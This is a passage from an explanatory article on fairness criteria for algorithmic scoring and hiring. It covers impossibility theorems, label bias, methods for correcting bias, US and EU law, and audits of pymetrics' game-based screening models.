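Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem for scores. They set three conditions: the strict version of calibration, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. A program can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

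Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Suppose qualified people have the same average score, h, in both groups, and unqualified people have the same average score, l. Then p = p × h + (1−p) × l, so l = p/(1−p) × (1−h). In the example, this gives l = 1 − h for group A and l = 0.25 × (1 − h) for group B. Both can be true only if h = 1 and l = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and the conflict would disappear. A program could then meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though it would be useless for choosing among applicants.

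The theorem applies to scores produced by any method. Recruiters who estimate each applicant's chance of success face the same conflict, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer people to software.

### Does the conflict matter?

Approximate equality may be enough, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a program which nearly meets all three conditions must nearly fit one of the two exceptions. How close a program can come to meeting all three depends on the base rates. If group B had 450 qualified applicants instead of 200, the false positive rates would be 25% and 20.5% and the impact ratio would be 0.9, which many employers and regulators would accept. When PPV and the false negative rate are equal across the groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, so the software passes the four-fifths rule as long as B has at least 400 qualified applicants.

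More accurate software resolves only part of the conflict. Suppose it selected 95% of the qualified applicants and 95% of those it selected were qualified. The false positive rates would fall to 5% and 1.25%, a difference most people could accept, but the impact ratio would still be 0.4. So the conflict matters little in practice when base rates are close, but it still matters when they are as far apart as in the example.

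Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue more radically that the theorems show a clash between several flawed definitions, not that fairness is impossible. In their view, the builder should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how many people in each group are far from the cut-off and therefore easy to judge. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Equalising the error rates would mean treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse, because of their group.

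Hedden supports part of this view with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. A program reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the program ignores the rooms. Suppose the coins land in exactly the proportions on their labels:

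| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People the program predicts as heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among heads predictions | 75% | 60% |

The program violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria and rules out all but calibration as necessary conditions for fairness, though he thinks violating one of the other ten may still be evidence that something is wrong.

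The argument refutes the view that unequal error rates prove unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) also rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But the coin labels contain everything anyone could know about how the coins will land, while a real program often has worse information about some groups than others, and its builder can do something about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its builder could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises another reply to Hedden, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

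Calibration alone is a weak safeguard, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank could score applicants only by where they live and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white borrowers in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank still turns away creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk areas.

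Calibration can also require information that a blind program leaves out. In Broward County, Florida, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, because the program ignored gender. A judge who used one cut-off for everyone would have detained women who were less likely to reoffend than men he released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this.

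In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) apply the criticism to college admissions. A college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class would get less of both under several popular formulas than by pursuing those aims directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their criticism also applies to formulas that require only approximate equality. But to pursue its aims directly, a college has to say how much preparation it would give up for how much diversity, and people disagree about that at least as much as about the formulas. In the United States, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling also bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

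### When the record of who is qualified is biased

Equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration all rely on Y, the record of who turned out to be qualified. Suppose that group B in the worked example really had 500 qualified applicants too, but biased managers would have given good ratings to only 200 of them. According to the records, the software still selects 75% of the qualified people in each group. In reality, it selects at most 200 of B's 500 qualified applicants, or 40%. The recorded false positive rates differ, but the difference is the same as it would be if the ratings were accurate, so comparing them doesn't expose the bias. Demographic parity doesn't use the ratings, so the gap in selection rates is visible even when the ratings are biased. This is a good reason to check selection rates, even for people who don't think they should be exactly equal.

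Such bias is plausible in hiring. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. Personal relationships with managers can raise ratings, which disadvantages minority employees where few managers come from their group.

The best-documented case is the health algorithm that used past spending to measure sickness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, could measure its effect because they had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The health system automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment in a programme of extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

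A program can be perfectly calibrated for spending but badly calibrated for illness, so an auditor who checked only the outcome it predicted could miss the problem. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients, and that a prototype correction then reduced the bias by 86% on one measure by predicting a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone.

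Giving a model more data can make this kind of bias worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the one in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, since police there make more arrests for the same conduct. But a model that predicts future arrests will rate that person as the greater risk, because police are more likely to arrest them again. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting crime, even though it gets worse at predicting arrests. But the builder has to make assumptions about actual crime, which nobody records in full, to know when to leave something out.

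Even an accurate record can perpetuate an earlier injustice. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give the example of a disabled borrower who fails to repay a loan because employers discriminated against him. A lender's program could satisfy equalized odds and still classify him simply as a bad risk.

### Which groups, and who decides

A program can satisfy a fairness formula for race and for gender and still fail it for a combination of the two. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men apply, and the software selects 20 Black women, 40 Black men, 40 white women and 20 white men. The selection rate is 30% for both Black and white applicants, and 30% for both women and men. But the rate for Black women is 20%, half the rate for Black men or white women.

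Checking every combination of characteristics soon produces groups that are too small to compare reliably. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 groups, so 1,000 applicants would average about 31 per group. Gaps between groups of that size are often due to chance. The philosopher Lily Hu, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that even calibration can't hold for every possible group unless the predictions are perfect. Somebody therefore has to choose which groups matter, and Hedden's defence of calibration doesn't settle that choice.

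It is also hard to decide which traits are part of belonging to a group. Beigang proposes comparing people who are alike in every respect except race, and requiring equalized odds and predictive parity among those matched pairs. This could remove much of the conflict, because matching can bring the base rates closer together. But if a Black applicant has a lower income than a white one, it is unclear whether they are different cases or whether lower income is part of what being Black in that society involves. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take the second view of similar cases, arguing that a model that rewards a mathematics degree is not blind to gender if people steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it.

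The law does not specify which fairness formula programmers must use. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test for establishing discrimination and calls it crude, since it can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed a bill, which never passed, requiring equal error rates across groups for the risk tools courts use before trial. Under the identity above, that requirement would have ruled out predictive parity for any imperfect tool wherever reoffending rates differed between groups.

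Public opinion could also guide the choice of formula. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examines how infra-marginality affects what people consider fair. But even if a large majority preferred one formula, that would not make it compatible with the others or correct a biased record of who is qualified.

Dwork and colleagues would take part of the decision away from the company that uses the software. They want the measure of similarity between people to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The company could then pursue its own aims within the limits set by that measure. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, the manufacturer defended its product with a measure the product already satisfied.

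## Building a fairness rule into a scoring model

A company whose scoring model fails the chosen formula can change the past cases the model learns from, the goal of its training, or the cut-offs that turn its scores into decisions. Each change requires data on who belongs to which group, at least while developers are building the model.

### Changing the past cases

The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed reweighting, which keeps every past case but changes how much it counts in training. The weight for people in group g with past result y is

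w(g, y) = P(G=g) × P(Y=y) / P(G=g, Y=y)

The weight for each combination of group and result is the share of cases it would make up if the two were unrelated, divided by the share it actually makes up. A combination that is rarer than it would be without a link between group and result therefore gets a weight above 1.

In the earlier employer example, managers accepted 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 equally qualified applicants from group B. Half of the applicants belong to A, and the managers accepted 45% of all applicants. If group and acceptance were unrelated, accepted members of A would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of all applicants. They make up 30%, so their weight is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75.

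| Group and past decision | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, rejected | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, accepted | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| B, rejected | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

In the weighted cases, both groups have an acceptance rate of 45%. The weighting also removes the proxy's effect in that example. A model that used only the part of town where people lived gave northerners 0.54 and southerners 0.36. Trained on the weighted cases, it gives everyone 0.45, because the part of town had predicted acceptance only through group membership. The finished model can score people without information about their group.

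The example works out neatly because the groups have no other differences. Reweighting equalises the records, but the model's decisions can still be unequal. If members of A have more experience, and experience predicts acceptance within each group, the model will still select more of A. Reweighting also pushes towards demographic parity (equal selection rates). That makes sense if biased managers caused the gap in the records, but much less sense if the groups really differed in qualifications.

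Sometimes a model learns bias from particular people whose ratings it is trained on. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, studied this using 100 recorded job interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company that sells automated interview scoring and employs two of the researchers. They recruited 926 people in the United States and 1,133 in India with experience in human resources. Each person judged three interviews, rated how likely they were to hire each applicant, and answered questionnaires about their own thinking and attitudes.

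An applicant's rating depended partly on who gave it. In both countries, people who trusted their feelings gave higher ratings, as did people who habitually hold out for the best possible option. Americans who scored high on patriotism gave lower ratings to the applicants, who were Indian. Only 317 of the Indian participants passed the attention checks, but the researchers found similar results whether or not people passed.

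Teodorescu and colleagues suggest correcting for the software's own bias. They would estimate that bias by comparing the software's score with the average mark from the graders who have the least of these traits, which they treat as close to ideal. This assumes that the software errs by the same amount for every applicant, but then the correction would move every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged, so it couldn't close a gap between men and women. The researchers call the method preliminary and do not report a test of it.

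A simpler correction is to subtract each grader's average mark from every mark they gave. If graders see a random mix of applicants, this adjusts for those who are harsh on everyone, but not for those who are harsh only on women.

### Putting a price on the gap during training

Developers can instead build the formula into the training itself. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published a widely used way of doing this in 2018, called the reductions approach. For demographic parity, the training objective for a model M becomes

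minimise error(M), subject to |P(D=1 | G=A) − P(D=1 | G=B)| ≤ ε

As before, D=1 means the software selects the applicant. The developers choose ε, the largest gap they will tolerate, such as 0.02 for two percentage points. Equalized odds requires two such limits, one for qualified applicants and one for unqualified ones.

Ordinary training procedures add up errors case by case and can't handle a condition on whole groups. Agarwal and colleagues get round this by giving the gap a price, λ. If A is the group with the higher selection rate, the training minimises

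error(M) + λ × [P(D=1 | G=A) − P(D=1 | G=B) − ε]

The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a model with the price at zero.
2. Measure the gap. Raise the price if the gap is larger than ε, and lower it if the gap is smaller.
3. Turn the price into a surcharge for selecting a member of A and a discount for selecting a member of B, and train a new model with those costs.
4. Repeat until neither retraining nor a new price makes much difference.

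The software keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers, which would be hard to explain to the rejected applicant.

Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group and the fairness penalty has a weight of 0.1. One mistake adds 1/200 = 0.005 to the error, and selecting one more member of A adds a penalty of 0.1/100 = 0.001, or a fifth of a mistake. If an applicant from A has a probability p of being qualified, selecting them adds the equivalent of (1 − p) + 0.2 mistakes on average, and rejecting them adds p. Selecting them gives the lower total only when p is above 0.6. For a member of B, selection subtracts the 0.2 instead of adding it, which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

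If the model's inputs include each person's group, the fairness penalty works like a separate cut-off for each group. If the developers leave the group column out, the penalty can work only through proxies. In the divided town, the model would close the same gap by favouring southerners, including the one in five who belong to A, over northerners, including those who belong to B. Some of the help meant for B would therefore go to members of A.

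A cruder alternative is to train many ordinary models with different settings and keep one with a small gap between groups. The hiring company pymetrics did something similar, checking models against the four-fifths rule before choosing one.

### Moving the cut-offs after training

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016 to leave the model alone and choose a cut-off for each group. Suppose a calibrated model scores 1,000 applicants from each group:

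| Score | Group A: applicants (qualified) | Group B: applicants (qualified) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 (320) | 100 (80) |
| 0.6 | 200 (120) | 200 (120) |
| 0.4 | 150 (60) | 300 (120) |
| 0.2 | 250 (50) | 400 (80) |
| Total | 1,000 (550) | 1,000 (400) |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, the software selects 440 of the 550 qualified members of A, or 80%, but only 200 of the 400 qualified members of B, or 50%. It decides correctly for 71.5% of all applicants.

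Lowering B's cut-off to 0.3 brings in the 300 people who scored 0.4. The software now selects 320 of B's 400 qualified applicants, which is also 80%. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this condition equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns qualified people. Only 120 of these 300 people are qualified, so the share of correct decisions falls to 68.5%. The software now also accepts people from B who scored 0.4 but rejects people from A with the same score, who are just as likely to be qualified.

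### When equality helps nobody

Full equalized odds is harder to reach, because unqualified applicants in both groups must also have equal chances of selection. After the change, the software selects 280 of the 600 unqualified members of B (47%) and 160 of the 450 in A (36%).

The most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds exactly with these scores is to put B's cut-off back at 0.5 and make the decisions about A less accurate. The software would randomly accept 325 of the 400 people in A who scored 0.8 and 25 of the 200 who scored 0.6. In each group, half of the qualified applicants and a sixth of the unqualified ones would then get in. Compared with the single cut-off, 165 qualified members of A would lose their places and nobody in B would gain one. The share of correct decisions would fall to 67.5%.

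An organization can satisfy a fairness rule by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. A bank could do this by making fewer loans, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies would have to give any job it denied one applicant to another.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that exact equality can make decisions less accurate than they could be for every group but one, because the software has to decide some cases by lottery. In one of their examples, allowing a difference of five percentage points removes the need for a lottery. Developers can also add a condition that no group's qualified members do worse than before. In the earlier example, that would rule out the lottery but still allow developers to lower B's cut-off, which would leave a gap between the groups' unqualified applicants.

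### What the methods cost in accuracy

For years, researchers assumed that adjusting cut-offs was too simple to be the best method, and they published hundreds of papers proposing improvements. Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes distorted comparisons between the methods. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so a new method could look better merely because its model was more accurate. They also compared methods that allowed some inequality with cut-offs set for exact equality, which reduces accuracy more.

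Cruz and Hardt corrected the first mistake with a step they call unprocessing. For each model trained under a fairness constraint, they chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are without the constraint. They then adjusted the cut-offs of the model with the best scores to allow different amounts of inequality, so they could compare it with each other model at the same level of fairness.

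The researchers trained more than 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from a US census survey and covered 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, with tasks that included predicting income, employment and health insurance. The fairness rule was equalized odds across the four largest racial groups. At every level of inequality in error rates between groups, adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate model was at least as accurate as every other method, within the statistical margin of error.

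Of the other methods, those that change the training procedure did best. These included the reductions approach, though its main version took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. The two methods that alter the data did worse, and one became highly fair only by losing a lot of accuracy. Neither was Kamiran and Calders's reweighting, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have done.

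Before a fairness rule was added, the most accurate income model's chance of predicting "high income" for people with the same true income level differed by up to 38 percentage points between racial groups. The gap was 16 points when the data included only Black and white people. A rule that covers more groups therefore has a larger gap to correct.

Fairness methods don't always reduce accuracy. On three of the five census datasets, the model with the best underlying scores was one trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may explain some of this. They also give a theoretical reason why adjusting cut-offs works so well. If a model's scores are already close to the best possible predictions, adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best possible way of equalising error rates. Scores that good are plausible for large tables of census data, but a small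 firm with a few hundred past hires is unlikely to have them. Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images.

### Why a rule can fail on new applicants

In this comparison, Cruz and Hardt set the cut-offs on one part of a survey and tested them on another. An employer uses a model on people who apply later, and a formula that held in testing may not hold for them.

One reason is chance. Suppose the software really selects 80% of qualified members of B, and the test data contain 100 such people. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so about one test in twenty would give a figure below 72% or above 88%. With 10,000 people, that range is less than a percentage point either way. Small minorities therefore get the least reliable guarantees. Chance also matters when a developer tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, because that gap may be small partly by luck.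 This is a real risk, since models can vary widely in accuracy and fairness, as Cruz and Hardt found when they trained 50 versions of each method with randomly chosen settings.

The mix of applicants can also change. Say the employer in the cut-off example starts recruiting at a college that attracts strong candidates from B. Next year's 1,000 applicants from B include 300 who score 0.8, 300 who score 0.6, 200 who score 0.4 and 200 who score 0.2. The scores are still accurate, so 540 of these applicants are qualified. The lower cut-off of 0.3 now lets in 500 of the 540, or 93%, compared with 80% of qualified applicants from A. A single cut-off of 0.5 would have let in 78% of those from B. Keeping the old correction therefore replaces a 2-point gap in A's favour with a 13-point gap in B's favour.

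A customer may also use a different cut-off from the one the developer tested. With the original applicants and a single cut-off for everyone, the gap between qualified members of A and B is 38 percentage points at a cut-off of 0.7, 30 points at 0.5 and 11 points at 0.3. Teodorescu and colleagues found the same pattern in their automated interview scores, where the difference in error rates between men and women shrank as the cut-off fell. They suggest lowering the cut-off for everyone. The employer can do this without knowing anyone's gender when it makes the decision, but it will have more people to interview.

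Finally, an employer can't check how many qualified applicants the model wrongly rejects unless it hires some rejected applicants anyway or finds out how they did elsewhere. All of these are reasons to repeat the test on new applicants, which means continuing to collect data on their race and gender.

### The legal bind in the United States

An employer risks a claim of disparate impact by leaving a gap between groups alone, and a claim of disparate treatment by treating the groups differently to close it. The law on separate cut-offs in hiring is fairly clear. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores applicants arguably counts as such a test. US employers are therefore least free to use separate cut-offs, the method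 that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

Reweighting and constrained training are harder to classify, because the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone without knowing their group. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters a promotion exam. White firefighters did better, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the ruling allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Developers who correct a model before anyone applies can argue that they are doing the same.

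The Trump administration has taken a much stricter view. Executive Order 14281, the April 2025 order that gave disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, also revoked earlier presidential approvals of the doctrine, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the department said would help to implement the order. The opinion is addressed to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

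The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, including the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Its main argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. It would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, with three limits:

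- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.
- The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- That person must also identify an alternative that causes less of a gap and works equally well for the employer, including on cost.

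The last condition makes the accuracy figures matter legally. If a fairer model's predictions are even slightly worse, the employer can argue that the model does not work equally well.

The opinion also affects corrections made before anyone applies. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A developer who trains a model with a demographic parity constraint for race has that purpose almost by definition, whether or not the finished model uses race as an input. On this reading, reweighting by race would be as suspect as separate cut-offs. A developer who switches to a better measure of job performance, and happens to narrow a gap as a result, faces less legal risk.

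However, the opinion is not a court ruling, and it doesn't amend Title VII or stop lawsuits by private individuals or under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about which agencies must follow it. *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (National Law Review, 2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies, while the law firm Epstein Becker Green says in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that it binds only the EEOC. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). Until judges rule on those arguments, a federal agency could object to a US employer correcting the gap, while a private plaintiff could object to the gap itself.

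Measuring the gap is less risky than correcting it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers now find it harder to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer who finds a gap creates a record of it and may have no safe way to respond.

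The government also plans to collect less data itself. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual workforce reports by race and sex that it has required from larger private employers since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Critics replied that the agency would lose a way to find discrimination. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so a company could still gather the data it needs to test a scoring model, but outsiders would have less data for comparison.

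### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

European developers have faced a different obstacle. EU data-protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not gender. A company may therefore lack the data on race that it needs to check its model for racial bias.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already had an exception for this, and a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus widened it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the new Article 4a. Companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, may process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must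 also limit re-use of the data, protect it with up-to-date security, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The law firm DLA Piper notes that developers must meet all of these conditions.

The amendment extends the permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes this as an exception for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to allow such processing only where strictly necessary and within clear limits.

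A developer who may use ethnicity data to correct a model still may not treat applicants differently by ethnicity, because EU equality law forbids direct discrimination, apart from limited forms of positive action. The duty to delete the data is also easier to meet with some methods than others. A developer can reweight past cases or train under a constraint, then delete the ethnicity data and keep using the model. Separate cut-offs require each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs. Checking whether a correction still works when the mix of applicants changes also requires ethnicity data, so a company that has deleted its data would have to collect it again and justify doing so.

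## A hiring company that built the rule in, and what happened

The best-documented test of a fairness rule in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a US company that screens job applicants with online games. It says it checks every model against the four-fifths rule before an employer uses it. In 2020 it let a group of university researchers inspect that check. It later gave another group its records of about 4.2 million applications, which show how the models treated real applicants.

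pymetrics sells its games as a remedy for human bias. It told employers that unconscious bias makes hiring decisions unfair, citing research in which white applicants got 36% more callbacks than Black applicants (pymetrics, 2023).

### How pymetrics builds a model

According to Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, an analyst from pymetrics first asks the employer what the job involves and how it measures performance. The employer then picks good performers who already have the job, typically 50 to 100, to play twelve games adapted from psychology experiments. The software turns each person's play into a list of numbers, called features. The version that Wilson and colleagues examined had 64 features.

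These employees are the positive examples. For comparison, pymetrics selects past players from its database who resemble the likely applicants. It then trains a support vector machine, a type of classifier (a program that sorts cases into two classes). The program represents each person as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that best separates the good employees from the comparison group. An applicant's score depends on which side of the boundary they are on and how far they are from it.

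Pymetrics applies the fairness rule when it chooses between models. Its software searches for the set of features that predicts best with the least bias. It tests the models on a group of past players, usually more than 10,000, who volunteered their race and gender. This group contains equal numbers from each racial group, and the models aren't trained on it.

Suppose a model that uses all the features passes 60% of white players and 42% of Black players in the test group. The impact ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70, so the model fails. Without a feature related to risk-taking, the rates become 57% and 48%, and the ratio rises to 0.84. pymetrics would use the second model even if it were slightly worse at recognising good employees.

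A model must have an impact ratio above 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, the cut-offs that separate "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended" applicants. If no model passes, the analyst can ask the employer to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or pymetrics can abandon the project. The finished model has no information about race or gender. The company says it also re-tests models every year on actual applicants and replaces any that fail.

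### The audit

Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the other four, from Northeastern University, say that the company's staff did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the findings, so the payment couldn't depend on them. If the auditors found a problem, they were free to publish it after giving the company 30 days to fix it.

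The auditors read pymetrics' code and confirmed that it calculated the impact ratio correctly and gave the models no data on race or gender. They also fed in manipulated data about the employees used as examples, as a malicious employer might, but could not produce a biased model without the code flagging it. The software did not stop a careless data scientist from uploading an untested model. However, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

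They also looked at missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median player's result. This could suit some groups worse than others, because groups often played differently. Other ways of filling the gaps barely changed the impact ratios.

pymetrics passed. But the auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, and not to test combinations of race and gender. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, and they did not check the yearly re-tests of models in use. They also warned that the test group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. They considered the re-tests a reasonable safeguard against this, although they had not audited them.

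### Testing 1,746 positions separately

The later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), does cover models in use. It analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The models recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and nobody could read them all.

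When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every group passed the four-fifths rule. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result. But the US guidelines apply the rule to one job at a time, so Bommasani's team also tested each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race.

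| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Missing recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

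The last column shows how many more applications from each group the models would have recommended if they had selected that group at the same rate as the most selected group in those positions. For Black applicants, the 11,513 missing recommendations come from 39,986 applications, so the average gap in the 82 positions was about 29 percentage points, and the models missed the threshold by a wide margin.

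A researcher who tests hundreds of positions will find some large gaps by chance. The figures in the table include a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. Without it, the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136.

Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions. But results looked worse for combinations of race and gender, which pymetrics's standard test did not cover, than for race alone. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

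### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's authors, illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
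|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Each position fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and with 200 applicants per group, chance is an unlikely explanation. When the positions are combined, selection rates look equal across groups, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

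In the real data, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so the gaps against Black applicants were probably diluted by fairer positions more than cancelled by opposite gaps. Suppose nine positions recommend 58% of both groups, and a tenth recommends 60% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. If all ten get the same number of applications from each group, the pooled rates are 58.2% and 55.7%, a ratio of 0.96. A vendor with enough fair models can pass a pooled test even if some of its models are very unfair.

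Testing each position separately requires many applicants per position. More than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. In positions that barely had enough, only a very large gap would be statistically significant.

### Why might a model pass its test and fail in use?

Nobody has established the cause. Bommasani and colleagues say they have no causal evidence, so the explanations below are conjecture.

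In an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, one game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. She also guesses that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse, so the models learned to favour similar people. Both guesses could explain where a racial gap came from, but not why pymetrics's test missed it, since the test compares the groups' pass rates whatever the cause.

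A mismatch between the test group and the real applicants would explain that. The players in the test group had applied for many different jobs in many countries. If the Black applicants for a particular finance job played differently from the Black players in the test group, the measured ratio would be wrong for that job. Wilson and colleagues had warned about this risk.

Some models may also not have undergone the standard test. The records begin in 2018, but the auditors examined the code as it stood in 2020. They found a client that had requested extensive changes to the test, and they did not vouch for customised models.

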